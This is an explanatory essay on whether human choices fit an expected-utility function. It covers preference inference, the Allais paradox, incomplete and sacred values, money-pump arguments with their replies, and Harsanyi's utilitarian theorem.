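Suppose Dan loses every chess game he plays. We would normally say he wants to win and plays badly, but other explanations fit his games equally well.

| What Dan wants | How he chooses his moves |
|---|---|
| To win | He picks the move that serves his goal worst |
| To lose | He picks the move that serves his goal best |
| Nothing in particular | He makes the losing move whatever his goal is |

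Watching more games won't help us choose between the three explanations. The worst move for winning is always the best move for losing, so all three predict the same moves in every position.

In 2018 the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a planner, which is a rule for turning goals into actions. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour. This is easy to prove, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the goal is.

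Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the silly explanations by choosing the simplest one, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation. From a program that states Dan's goal and planner, we can also work out how he will behave, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that only describes his behaviour. But we need to add only a little to that shortest program to state an explanation in which he wants to make exactly the moves he makes, and makes them perfectly. This explanation, which uses the 0-and-1 function again, is about as simple as any can be. A realistic account of Dan's ambitions, habits and blind spots is probably longer.

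Reversing the right explanation would add only a few instructions to it. Suppose Dan wants to win but can see only two moves ahead. In the reversed explanation, he wants to lose, but he always looks two moves ahead and picks the move that serves that goal worst. Asking him doesn't settle the matter by itself, because his answer is also behaviour. He may say that he wants to win because he does, or because he wants to lose and always misreports it.

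### What would settle it

To get any further, we need assumptions about what people can want and how they make mistakes. Suppose Dan cares only about the result of the game, and picks moves that serve his goal better than random moves would. We can then have him play a program that moves at random. If he usually beats it, he wants to win, even if he loses to everyone else. The first assumption rules out the explanation that he wanted to make exactly those moves for their own sake, and the second rules out the explanation that he wants to lose but picks moves that work against that goal.

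The same difficulty arises in the Allais problem. Suppose Anna faces each pair 100 times, and chooses A 90 times and D 80 times. If we set no limit on how often she could make mistakes, each row of this table would fit her choices.

| What she really prefers | Mistakes in the first pair | Mistakes in the second pair | Does an expected-utility function fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10% | 80% | Yes |
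| B and D | 90% | 20% | Yes |
| A and D | 10% | 20% | No |

If we assume she makes mistakes less than half the time in each pair, only the last row is left, and no expected-utility function fits her preferences. Without a limit on her mistakes, we could say she maximises expected utility whatever she chose.

The assumption that people are usually right is plausible but can fail. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants who had accepted dominance chose the worse option in the question about $9.75. We can still call their choice a mistake, because raising some of the prizes in the option they chose, without lowering any, turns it into the other option.

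Savage thought his numbered tickets exposed a mistake in the same way. But to see the dominance mistake, people only need to prefer more money to less. To accept Savage's argument, they also have to agree that the 89 shared tickets don't matter, which Allais denied.

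## What if some values cannot be ranked or traded against each other?

A person who corrects a mistake has a preference that her choice didn't match, but sometimes a person may have no preference between her options. Suppose Farah can train as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and after months of thought she doesn't prefer either career to the other. Then the salary for the law job goes up by $1,000 a year. She prefers the better-paid law job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to music.

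If Farah had been indifferent between law and music at the start, the raise would have made her prefer law. By transitivity, someone who values the two equally and prefers better-paid law to law must also prefer better-paid law to music. So Farah preferred neither at the start and wasn't indifferent, which means her preferences are incomplete and no single utility function can represent them exactly.

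Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The example of the two careers comes from Joseph Raz, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version he credited to Howard Raiffa. Farah easily notices the $1,000 when she compares the two law jobs, which answers the objection that the sum is too small for her to notice.

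### Four explanations

Raz considered which career is better, as well as which one a person prefers. He concluded that the two careers are incomparable, because neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Ruth Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with a bad one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and improving slightly at each step until we reach Michelangelo. Chang argues that a small improvement in one respect can't make two artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". A similar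 argument would show that a heap of sand is still a heap after we have removed every grain, since removing one grain never seems to make the difference. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, denies that the hard cases are just borderline cases of a vague word.

Broome thinks vagueness is the whole explanation. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and similarly it may be indeterminate which career is better. Suppose we keep raising the lawyer's pay until law is clearly better. If there were a range of salaries where neither career was better, its upper edge would presumably be blurred. At some salaries it would be false that music is better, but unclear whether law is. Broome argues that law must then be better, because we can deny that music is better but can't deny that law is. The edge would then be sharp rather than blurred, so he concludes that no such range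 exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have given counterexamples to the principle behind this argument.

The last explanation is ignorance. One career may be better for Farah, or she may already have a ranking that she hasn't worked out. In that case an ordinary utility function could fit her preferences, even though nobody knows what it is.

A person can have a complete ranking of options by preference even when the options can't be completely ranked by how good they are. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either of them. On this view, Farah's sister could prefer law and her brother could prefer music, each with a complete ranking, without either making a mistake.

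### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can't rank two options. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from their axioms and showed that some expected-utility function still respects every preference such a person has. But that function also ranks options that she doesn't. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of functions can represent her preferences exactly if they meet the other standard axioms. She ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q if and only if

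expected utility of p ≥ expected utility of q, for every function in the set.

Two functions are enough to represent Farah's preferences, one that gives more weight to security and one that gives more weight to creative work. If they rank two lotteries in opposite orders, she has no preference between the lotteries and isn't indifferent either.

| Option | Security function | Creativity function |
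|---|---|---|
| Law | 60 | 40 |
| Law with $1,000 more | 61 | 41 |
| Music | 40 | 60 |

Both functions rank better-paid law above law, so Farah prefers it. They disagree about law and music, and they still disagree after the raise.

Suppose every $1,000 adds one point to law on both functions. Law then beats music on both if its salary rises by more than $20,000, and loses on both if its salary falls by more than $20,000. Farah can't rank the careers anywhere in this $40,000 range. If she were instead indifferent at the original salary, any raise would make her prefer law and any cut would make her prefer music.

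The set also implies that Farah can prefer a lottery to an option she can't rank against either of its prizes. Suppose teaching scores 45 on both functions. She can't rank it against law or music, because each of them scores higher than teaching on one function and lower on the other. But a coin flip between law and music averages 50 on both functions, so she prefers the flip to teaching. If she had a single expected-utility function, she could prefer the flip only if she also preferred law or music to teaching, because the average of two numbers can't be above 45 unless at least one of them is.

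Averaging the two functions would give a single function that assigns 50 to both law and music and 51 to better-paid law. It would correctly rank better-paid law above law, but it would wrongly imply that Farah is indifferent between law and music and that the raise would make her prefer law to music. Burone and Decancq (2026) point out in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that incomplete preferences give only a range for a person's well-being, so a government that wants a complete ranking of who is worst off has to add a value judgement of its own.

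People can also be unable to rank options because they are unsure of the odds. Someone choosing health insurance may not know how likely she is to fall ill, even if she knows exactly how much she dislikes each outcome. The economist Truman Bewley represents such a person with one utility function and a set of probabilities. She prefers an option only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Her values still fit a single function even though her preferences are incomplete.

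### Letting people not choose

If we make Farah choose, her choice won't show whether she preferred the option she picked. An old story about the economist Thomas Schelling suggests a better test. He went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and went home with neither because he couldn't decide between them. He would have happily bought either if it had been the only one there.

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this with five headsets. Students saw every possible menu of two to five headsets. One group had to choose each time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, everyone made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had earlier put off choosing from that menu lost £1 in the first version and 50p in the second, and winners who changed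 their minds lost more.

The group that could put off choosing generally made more consistent choices. Most of those who put off choosing fitted a model of someone with transitive but incomplete preferences better than they fitted a utility function. In the first version they may have been paying for information, because they could try the headsets before the final choice. In the second version they learned nothing new, so information can't explain why they put off choosing, though they did get more time to think. The gain in consistency is weaker evidence of incomplete preferences than it seems, because a person with a complete ranking who sometimes makes mistakes would also look more consistent if she could skip the close calls.

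Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, while another paid $14 and $2 in the same cases. People could say that they ranked one gamble higher, ranked the two equally, or didn't know. An algorithm used their answers to predict which gamble they would prefer in a question they hadn't seen, and paid them accordingly. It ignored questions where they said they didn't know, so they had little reason to make up a preference.

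Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3 percent of comparisons. Doubts about the word of the day don't seem to be the main reason, because 37 percent of a separate group still said it at least once when Nielsen and Rigotti told them the exact odds. This is better evidence against a single utility function than results that uncertainty about the odds could explain.

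The same people also compared the gambles without the option of saying they didn't know. They reversed 14 percent of the preferences they had stated. If we count every reversal as a sign of incomplete preferences, 98 percent of people had them. This is very weak evidence, because each person stated more than 40 preferences on average, and someone who reversed one answer in 20 by accident would have nearly a 90 percent chance of at least one reversal. People reversed their answers most often on the questions where others said they didn't know. This is more informative because it suggests that some comparisons are harder than others, but hard comparisons could produce both hesitation and mistakes even if everyone had a complete ranking.

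Nielsen and Rigotti also review earlier experiments, including ones by Cohen and colleagues in the 1980s, Cubitt and colleagues in 2015, and Agranov and Ortoleva in 2020. The share of people who avoid a choice varies greatly depending on what happens when they avoid it.

| Experiment | How people could avoid choosing | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Say they didn't know, and let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
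| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Put off the choice for a small fee | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Say they didn't know, and have the question ignored | 39% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Let a random device choose | 50–75% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Say they were unsure, but still give a best guess | 87% |

The experiments used different options and questions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Still, quoting any one of these figures as the share of people with incomplete preferences would be a mistake.

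### Is randomising a sign of a gap?

Someone who lets a random device choose between options may be unable to rank them, or may want to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl tried to distinguish these explanations in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. Participants could bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, take a lottery with known odds, or randomise between the two. Cettolin and Riedl also measured how much participants would pay to randomise, because someone who wants to hedge should pay at least a little, while someone who can't rank the options has no reason to pay. About half the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts.

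A newer experiment does not rely on what people would pay. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) showed people two shapes and offered a prize for betting on the larger one. People also compared each bet with lotteries that offered the same prize at known odds. They could name a range of odds within which they wanted a coin toss to decide between the bet and the lottery.

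Suppose someone names the range from 45 to 55 percent for both bets. She would rather toss a coin between a 54 percent lottery and the bet on the left shape than take the lottery, and the same is true with the bet on the right shape. If she just likes hedging, she should also accept an even mixture of these two coin tosses in place of the lottery. Half of the mixture is the 54 percent lottery, which adds 27 percentage points to her chance of winning. The other half is split equally between the two bets, and exactly one of them wins, so it adds 25 points. She would then have a 52 percent chance of the prize when she could have had 54. No one who wants the prize should accept that, so liking to hedge can't explain her answers.

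Halevy and colleagues report that many choices fitted ordinary expected utility, but those that didn't often conflicted with even very flexible models of complete preferences. This is good evidence that people sometimes can't rank bets. But everyone in the experiment wanted the same prize, so the gaps were in their beliefs about the shapes. The urn experiment also concerned unknown odds, so neither result counts against a single utility function over outcomes.

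Incomplete preferences are also hard to refute. If we say that Farah can't rank any two careers, nothing she chooses will contradict us. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing such a claim can be computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. A set of utility functions is therefore worth using only if it predicts something, such as the range of salaries over which Farah will hesitate.

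### Values that people refuse to trade

Most parents wouldn't sell a child at any price, and unlike Farah choosing between careers, they wouldn't hesitate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if a community treats it as so important that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, he and Fiske note that people are offended when asked what their children or friendships are worth in money.

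Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 228 people to judge a hospital director named Robert. In one version of the story, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another dying boy. The table gives average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

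| Robert's decision | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saved Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Saved the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |

People were angrier with Robert if he had thought hard about the money first, even when he saved Johnny. But when he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

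Communities differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling things such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded.

These experiments measured what people thought of other people's trades, and nobody had to give anything up. People also seemed to think it was obvious how a child's life ranks against $1 million, so the experiments don't suggest that they were unable to rank the two. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make a decision easier because they rule out some trades from the start.

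Someone who would refuse any amount of money for something can still have an ordinary utility function. Suppose a mother's function gives her child's life 100 points and gives m dollars m/(m + 1,000,000) points. No amount of money is worth one point, so she would refuse any sum for her child. But $100 is worth about 0.0001 points, the same as her average loss from a one-in-a-million risk to the child's life. So she would drive across town with the child in the back seat to save $100 on a washing machine if the risk of a fatal crash was less than one in a million.

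When someone claims that some values are priceless, economists often reply that everyone takes small risks of death for small gains. This is a good reply to someone who says that a life has infinite value. If the mother gave safety absolute priority over money, as Ben did with length of life, she would refuse the drive, and no expected-utility function would fit her preferences.

The reply works less well if the mother objects to the act of selling. Raz argued that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons, so that someone who puts a price on a friendship is no longer a true friend. The mother can take small risks with her child's life and still think that selling the child would be a betrayal. We can represent her preferences by assigning a very low utility to "having sold my child", but then the function depends on what she has done as well as on who survives.

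### Do the refusals last?

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade they would otherwise refuse when someone describes it as a routine decision or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For example, Robert could say that the $1 million would save other patients. If that is true, he has given people new information about the outcome. But if only the wording changes and people's ranking changes with it, they have no fixed ranking of the outcomes themselves.

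*Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) says that research has mostly used low stakes. It argues that people must compromise on these values as the stakes rise, because no society can afford to spend without limit on every sacred cause. The argument is sound for budgets, but a community that ran out of money could still refuse to sell votes.

Offering more money can make people refuse a deal more firmly. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes an experiment about a deal over Iran's nuclear programme. Participants who considered the programme sacred expressed less support and more anger when the deal also included $40 billion for Iran. This conflicts with the assumption that adding money never makes a deal worse. But people may see the payment as a bribe, which changes what they would be agreeing to.

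### What would rule out a single function?

Many of these findings rule out only a simple function, such as one with a fixed price for everything.

| What someone does | What it rules out | What could still fit |
|---|---|---|
| She can't rank law and music before or after the raise, even when she knows all about both | Any single function that represents her preferences exactly | A set of functions |
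| She won't sell a friendship for any sum, but takes small risks with it | A fixed price in dollars | A function in which the value of money has an upper limit |
| She refuses every risk to her child's life, however small, whatever the gain | An expected-utility function | A ranking that puts safety first |
| She turns down a deal only because it includes money | A function in which more money is always better | A function that counts the insult |
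| She accepts a trade under one description and refuses it under another that gives the same information | Any single function over the results of the trade | A separate function for each description |

Farah's case is the most direct challenge to a single utility function, but "I don't know" may only mean that she hasn't finished thinking. We could let her try both careers, then ask again how large a raise or pay cut would decide her choice. If her $40,000 range shrinks to a single figure, she either had a ranking she didn't know about or has now formed one. If the range stays just as wide, ignorance is a much less plausible explanation.

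## Is it irrational not to have a utility function?

No utility function fits Farah's preferences over law and music, or Anna's over tea, coffee and water. Some writers think this makes Farah and Anna irrational, because a clever trader could take their money. In an essay quoted in *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a large family of theorems all support expected utility, and that anyone who can't be described as maximising it must sometimes give up things they want for nothing. Philosophers call a series of trades with this result a money pump. Whether a trader can build one depends on which axiom a person breaks.

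### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose Anna has a cup of tea and would always pay more than $1 to swap a drink for one she prefers. A trader offers her water in exchange for her tea and $1, and she accepts. He then offers coffee for the water and $1, and then tea for the coffee and $1. She accepts both offers, so she has tea again but $3 less.

Anna can escape if she knows the offers in advance and the trader leaves as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she trades her water for coffee, she will then trade the coffee for tea, paying another $2 in total. She prefers water to tea, so she would refuse the coffee. She ends up with the water, for which she was willing to pay $1.

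In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that looking ahead doesn't protect Anna. She again starts with tea, but now the trader leaves as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | She keeps the tea and pays $1 | She gets the second offer | Accept |
| Second | She swaps the tea for coffee | She gets the third offer | Accept |
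| Third | She swaps the tea for water | She keeps the tea | Accept |

She works backwards from the last offer, where she would take the water. Refusing the second offer would leave her with water, and she prefers coffee. Refusing the first would leave her with coffee, and she would rather pay $1 and have tea. So she pays $1 for tea she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in her wealth don't affect her preferences, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until she pays more than $1 million.

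In another version, the trader repeats any offer Anna refuses. That version works only if she expects to choose sensibly even after making a mistake. Gustafsson grants that she needn't expect this. In the table's version, every offer she expects to accept would end the trading, so her reasoning doesn't depend on what she would do after a mistake.

Anna could reply that she prefers coffee to "tea I paid for when I could have kept it free". This splits the outcomes again, and Gustafsson answers with a rule much like Broome's. He thinks the free tea shouldn't matter to her once she knows she won't end up with it. He also discusses Maurice, who may reasonably care about looking like a coward but not about which alternative he turned down. We can therefore offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without looking like a coward. If he still prefers mountaineering, his preferences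 really are cyclic. So the money pump, too, depends on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable.

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that don't form a cycle like Anna's. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a person can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three. If a cent is enough to break any tie, we can turn her preferences into a cycle:

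- She prefers three lumps for 2 cents to one lump for nothing.
- She prefers one lump for nothing to two lumps for 1 cent.
- She prefers two lumps for 1 cent to three lumps for 2 cents.

The trader can then make her the same three kinds of offer he made Anna. If a cent doesn't break her ties, she is in Farah's position, and he needs a money pump for people who can't rank their options.

### Can a trader exploit Farah?

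Suppose Farah has a contract for the law job with the $1,000 raise. A trader offers her the music career instead. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers her the law job without the raise, and she may accept that too. If she makes both trades, she loses $1,000 a year. Thornley credits this example to Chang.

Farah's preferences permit these trades but don't require them, so the trader can't move her in whichever direction suits him just because she has no preference between the options. If she stops after the first trade, she has only exchanged one career for another.

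Thornley suggests that she protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has given up law with the raise, she refuses law without it. This rule never makes her choose against her preferences, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose it made her take C when she preferred B, because B was worse than some option A that she had turned down. Since her strict preferences are transitive, C would also be worse than A. She would then have foreseen that everything still available would be worse than A, and kept A.

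He also checked the theorems that people cite for Yudkowsky's claim and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, like Savage's, is about which preferences an expected-utility function can represent, not about losses. "Dutch book" theorems do concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain a person's beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it proves that people who don't maximise expected utility could do better in some circumstances without doing worse in any. But it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to Farah.

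One reader replied with a short theorem. Suppose that for any two situations, there is an amount a person would pay, or would need to receive, to move from one to the other. If she would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, and no round trip costs her money overall, then she would need payment to go from C back to A. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes completeness, as the reader acknowledged.

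Gustafsson has a stronger argument for completeness, in which the trader makes up to four offers. Suppose Farah's law contract now includes a $2,000 raise, and the trader leaves once Farah accepts an offer.

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| First | Law with a $1,000 raise |
| Second | Law with no raise |
| Third | Music |
| Fourth | Music, for a $500 fee |

She might pay the fee at the fourth offer, since even with the fee she doesn't prefer law to music. To be safe, she would take the free music at the third. At the second, she might take law with no raise or wait for the music. Given these later choices, refusing the first offer could leave her with law and no raise, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to law with $1,000. So she accepts the first offer to be safe and gives up half her raise, although she could have kept all of it by refusing every offer.

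Thornley's rule blocks this argument. If Farah turns down law with $1,000, she won't later accept law with nothing, and if she turns down free music, she won't later pay $500 for it. She ends up with free music or the full raise. Gustafsson objects that options she no longer has shouldn't affect her choice, so it wouldn't be irrational for her to break the rule. But the rule can work even if breaking it wouldn't be irrational, because if Farah knows she will follow it, she has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson thinks refusing the first offer would be irrational even then, which is hard to accept when Farah loses nothing by refusing.

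### Does Farah end up with a utility function anyway?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this kind of rule. He builds on Bradley (2015), who denies in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires completeness or full transitivity. Bradley requires only that no chain of "at least as good as" judgements lead back to its start if any of them is a strict "better than". Under Petersen's rule, a person compares whole plans and may follow any that she finds acceptable, unless she earlier ranked another acceptable plan above it. He proves that she will never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, as long as she knows what choices may come. He also proves versions of this result for plans that depend on chance events.

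The rule might gradually give Farah a complete ranking. Suppose she turns down law with a raise, takes music, and then gets an unexpected offer of law without the raise. Under the rule, she has to stay with music, although she doesn't prefer it to the new offer. Petersen shows that this effect is limited if her options divide into groups where she can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. She can then always choose freely between at least one option from each group. But this guarantee doesn't cover Farah. Her careers don't divide into such groups, because a large enough raise makes law better than music.

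A different objection starts from *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023). Incomplete preferences resemble a committee whose members must all agree to any change. Farah's committee consists of her security function and her creativity function. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers she gets. Heads adds ten points on the security function and takes one off the creativity function, and tails adds ten on creativity and takes one off security. She can't rank either offer against refusing it. But if she plans to accept whichever comes, she gains 4.5 points on average on both functions. The committee therefore has a reason to agree in advance to accept either offer, and that agreement fixes a rate of exchange between security and creativity.

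Petersen's rule already allows for such deals, because it compares plans. Farah would reject the plan of refusing both offers. Wentworth objected that once she has picked a plan, she behaves as if she had a complete ranking. Petersen had already discussed a similar worry with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay. He is right about the mule's preferences. We could find a utility function to fit its walk, but if it walked to the water tomorrow, we would need a different one.

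### Two Allais problems and a coin

Gustafsson's money pump for independence uses Anna's original Allais choices. She prefers A, a certain $1 million, to B, which has a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. She also prefers D, a 10 percent chance of $5 million, to C, an 11 percent chance of $1 million. A trader tosses a coin and gives Anna C if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, he lets her pay $1 to swap C for D, or B for A. She accepts either swap because she prefers what she gets.

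| Before any prize | Chance of $5M | Chance of $1M | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads C, tails B | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Heads D, tails A | 5% | 50% | 45% |

Anna is certain to pay $1, and her overall chances of each prize are the same as before. If she looks ahead, she can foresee this, so when the trader offers to leave before the toss for 50 cents, she pays to avoid losing $1. But she could have had the same chances without paying anything by refusing every offer. Buchak's theory allows Anna's preferences, so anyone who follows it faces the same problem.

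This argument doesn't assume completeness. But Gustafsson needs both completeness and transitivity to extend it to the full independence axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, so doubts about completeness weaken the extended argument.

### Sticking to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that Anna should be resolute, which means choosing the best plan at the start and carrying it out. She would plan to refuse every swap, and then refuse them. A 2026 essay, *On The Independence Axiom*, defends this reply and compares independence to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, which mathematicians eventually learned to do without. The essay starts from Peter Hammond's 1988 result that independence follows if people carry out their plans and, at each point, consider only what can still happen. It keeps the first assumption and drops the second.

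Gustafsson thinks this fails at the moment of choice. If the coin lands tails, Anna holds B but would rather pay $1 and have A. If she keeps B, she chooses what she likes less. If she has stopped preferring A, she has avoided the loss by changing her preferences, which doesn't defend the ones she had. She could say that she cares about keeping to her plan, but he thinks it unreasonable to care about an old plan for its own sake. The essay's author replied that a person's preference may have been about the whole series of choices all along, so it doesn't change when the coin lands.

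What might have happened can sometimes be a good reason for a choice. In the essay's example, a parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but prefers tossing a coin to either. If the coin favours the daughter and the parent considers only what can still happen, she should want to toss it again. But surely she should give her daughter the car, because her son has had his fair chance. In Anna's case, nobody had a claim to either outcome of the coin toss. If Anna cares only about money, it's harder to see why B should be good enough for her just because heads would have given her C.

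The essay argues that people with a large safety net can safely take more risk. But as a commenter pointed out, people do the opposite in the Allais choices, playing safe when the other 89 tickets pay $1 million and gambling when those tickets pay nothing. So a safety net doesn't supply the missing reason for these choices.

The essay also appeals to ergodicity economics, which ranks gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time. If each bet multiplies a person's wealth, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed. If each bet adds to it, this means maximising the expected amount of money. One reader objected that someone who always maximises expected log wealth obeys independence and would often make the same choices as ergodicity economics recommends. The author replied that ergodicity economics changes its formula to suit the kind of bet, so a part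 that two gambles share can affect which one ranks higher. If so, it does violate independence, but we would still need a reason to care about the growth rate above all else.

In the discussion, Thornley gave the familiar defence that winning nothing would disappoint Anna more under B, so it counts as a different outcome. Another reader proposed a test in which the prizes go to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result. One person said they would still choose A and D in that case, but nobody mentioned an experiment that had run this test.

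The other reply to the money pump is to plan ahead and accept the cost. The essay first presented this as a way to avoid money pumps, but Thornley pointed out that on the usual definition it isn't, and the essay now includes a correction. Planning ahead cuts Anna's loss from $1 to 50 cents, but she still pays for something she could have had free.

### A loss or a price?

Anna might say that 50 cents is a small price for having the preferences she likes, and that she can refuse to deal with strangers who toss coins. Gustafsson replies that her rationality shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. David Lewis made a similar point about Dutch books. He thought the real fault was holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same bet, and that people had little to fear from cheats.

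This diagnosis fits Anna's cycle well. Even if she never meets a trader, she can't pick one of the three drinks without rejecting one she likes more. It fits her Allais choices less well, because she can make either choice on its own without trouble. She runs into difficulty when she faces one of the choices after a coin toss that could have led to the other. The diagnosis doesn't fit Farah at all, since she has no contradictory opinions about the two careers.

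Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is only close to a money pump. Suppose a man will pay $1 to remove any risk of sudden death, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A trader can collect the dollar however small the risk is, so the trader gives up almost nothing in return. The man's preferences may be unwise, but the dollar does buy him a little more safety, which he values above any amount of money. In a true money pump, he would pay for something he could have kept for free.

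Passing up a sure gain also doesn't always show that someone is irrational. Suppose a trader keeps offering Anna more money, without end, but takes it all back and charges a fee if she never stops. Whenever she stops, she could have got more by stopping later. Anyone who prefers more money to less would face the same problem, even a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Gustafsson therefore limits the evidence of irrationality to cases where people pay a trader for something they could have kept for free.

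Even a real loss may not make someone more consistent. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace lists four other conditions. The person must be able to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, want to change because of the loss, and be able to change their preferences. The third condition can fail because someone who approves of every trade might conclude that losing the money was good.

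### What a consistent person can want

Gustafsson's arguments apply only to someone who knows in advance what the trader may offer and wants to keep the money he takes. If the trader knows something she doesn't, losing money to him needn't mean she is irrational. And if she enjoys haggling, she might happily pay $3 for an afternoon of swapping drinks.

The case against circular preferences is strong for someone who meets these conditions. The case against Anna's Allais choices depends on whether she may stick to a plan, and Farah can avoid losses without ranking her careers. None of these arguments establishes what people should value. Anna can break her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and she can satisfy independence by choosing either A and C or B and D. A miser, a saint and a man who wants to lose at chess can all have expected-utility functions and refuse to pay a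 trader for what they already have.

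## Does ethics use the same utility function as decision theory?

An expected-utility function describes one person's ranking of lotteries, but ethics also has to weigh one person's gains against another's. Utilitarians do this by adding up how well off everyone is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi tried to justify it in his 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* by deriving a sum from the axioms of expected utility theory.

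### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about a fixed group of people and an impartial observer who ranks lotteries by how good they are overall. It has three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of the lotteries meets the VNM axioms.
- The observer's ranking meets them too.
- Whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

It follows that the observer's expected-utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones,

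W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If the observer also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

We can see why with two people. Suppose a charity can pay for a course for Gita, a trip for Hugo, both or neither. Each of them cares only about their own prize. The charity tosses a coin to decide, and the observer compares two ways of using the coin.

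| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Gita gets the course and Hugo gets the trip | Neither gets anything |
| Second lottery | Only Gita gets her prize | Only Hugo gets his prize |

Gita has an even chance of the course in both lotteries, and Hugo has an even chance of the trip. Both are therefore indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent too. If she gives "neither" a utility of 0, then

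½W(both) = ½W(course) + ½W(trip).

Doubling each side shows that she values the two prizes together at the sum of their separate values.

Next, suppose Gita's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for a full scholarship and 0.6 for the course. She is indifferent between the course and a 60 percent chance of the scholarship. If Hugo gets nothing either way, he is indifferent as well. The observer must then value the course at 0.6 times whatever she gives Gita's scholarship. If that is 10 points, the course is worth 6. If she gives Hugo's best prize 5 points, and the trip has a utility of 0.8 for him, the trip is worth 4 and both prizes together are worth 10. The weights in her sum are 10 and 5. (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with a similar example about fruit.)

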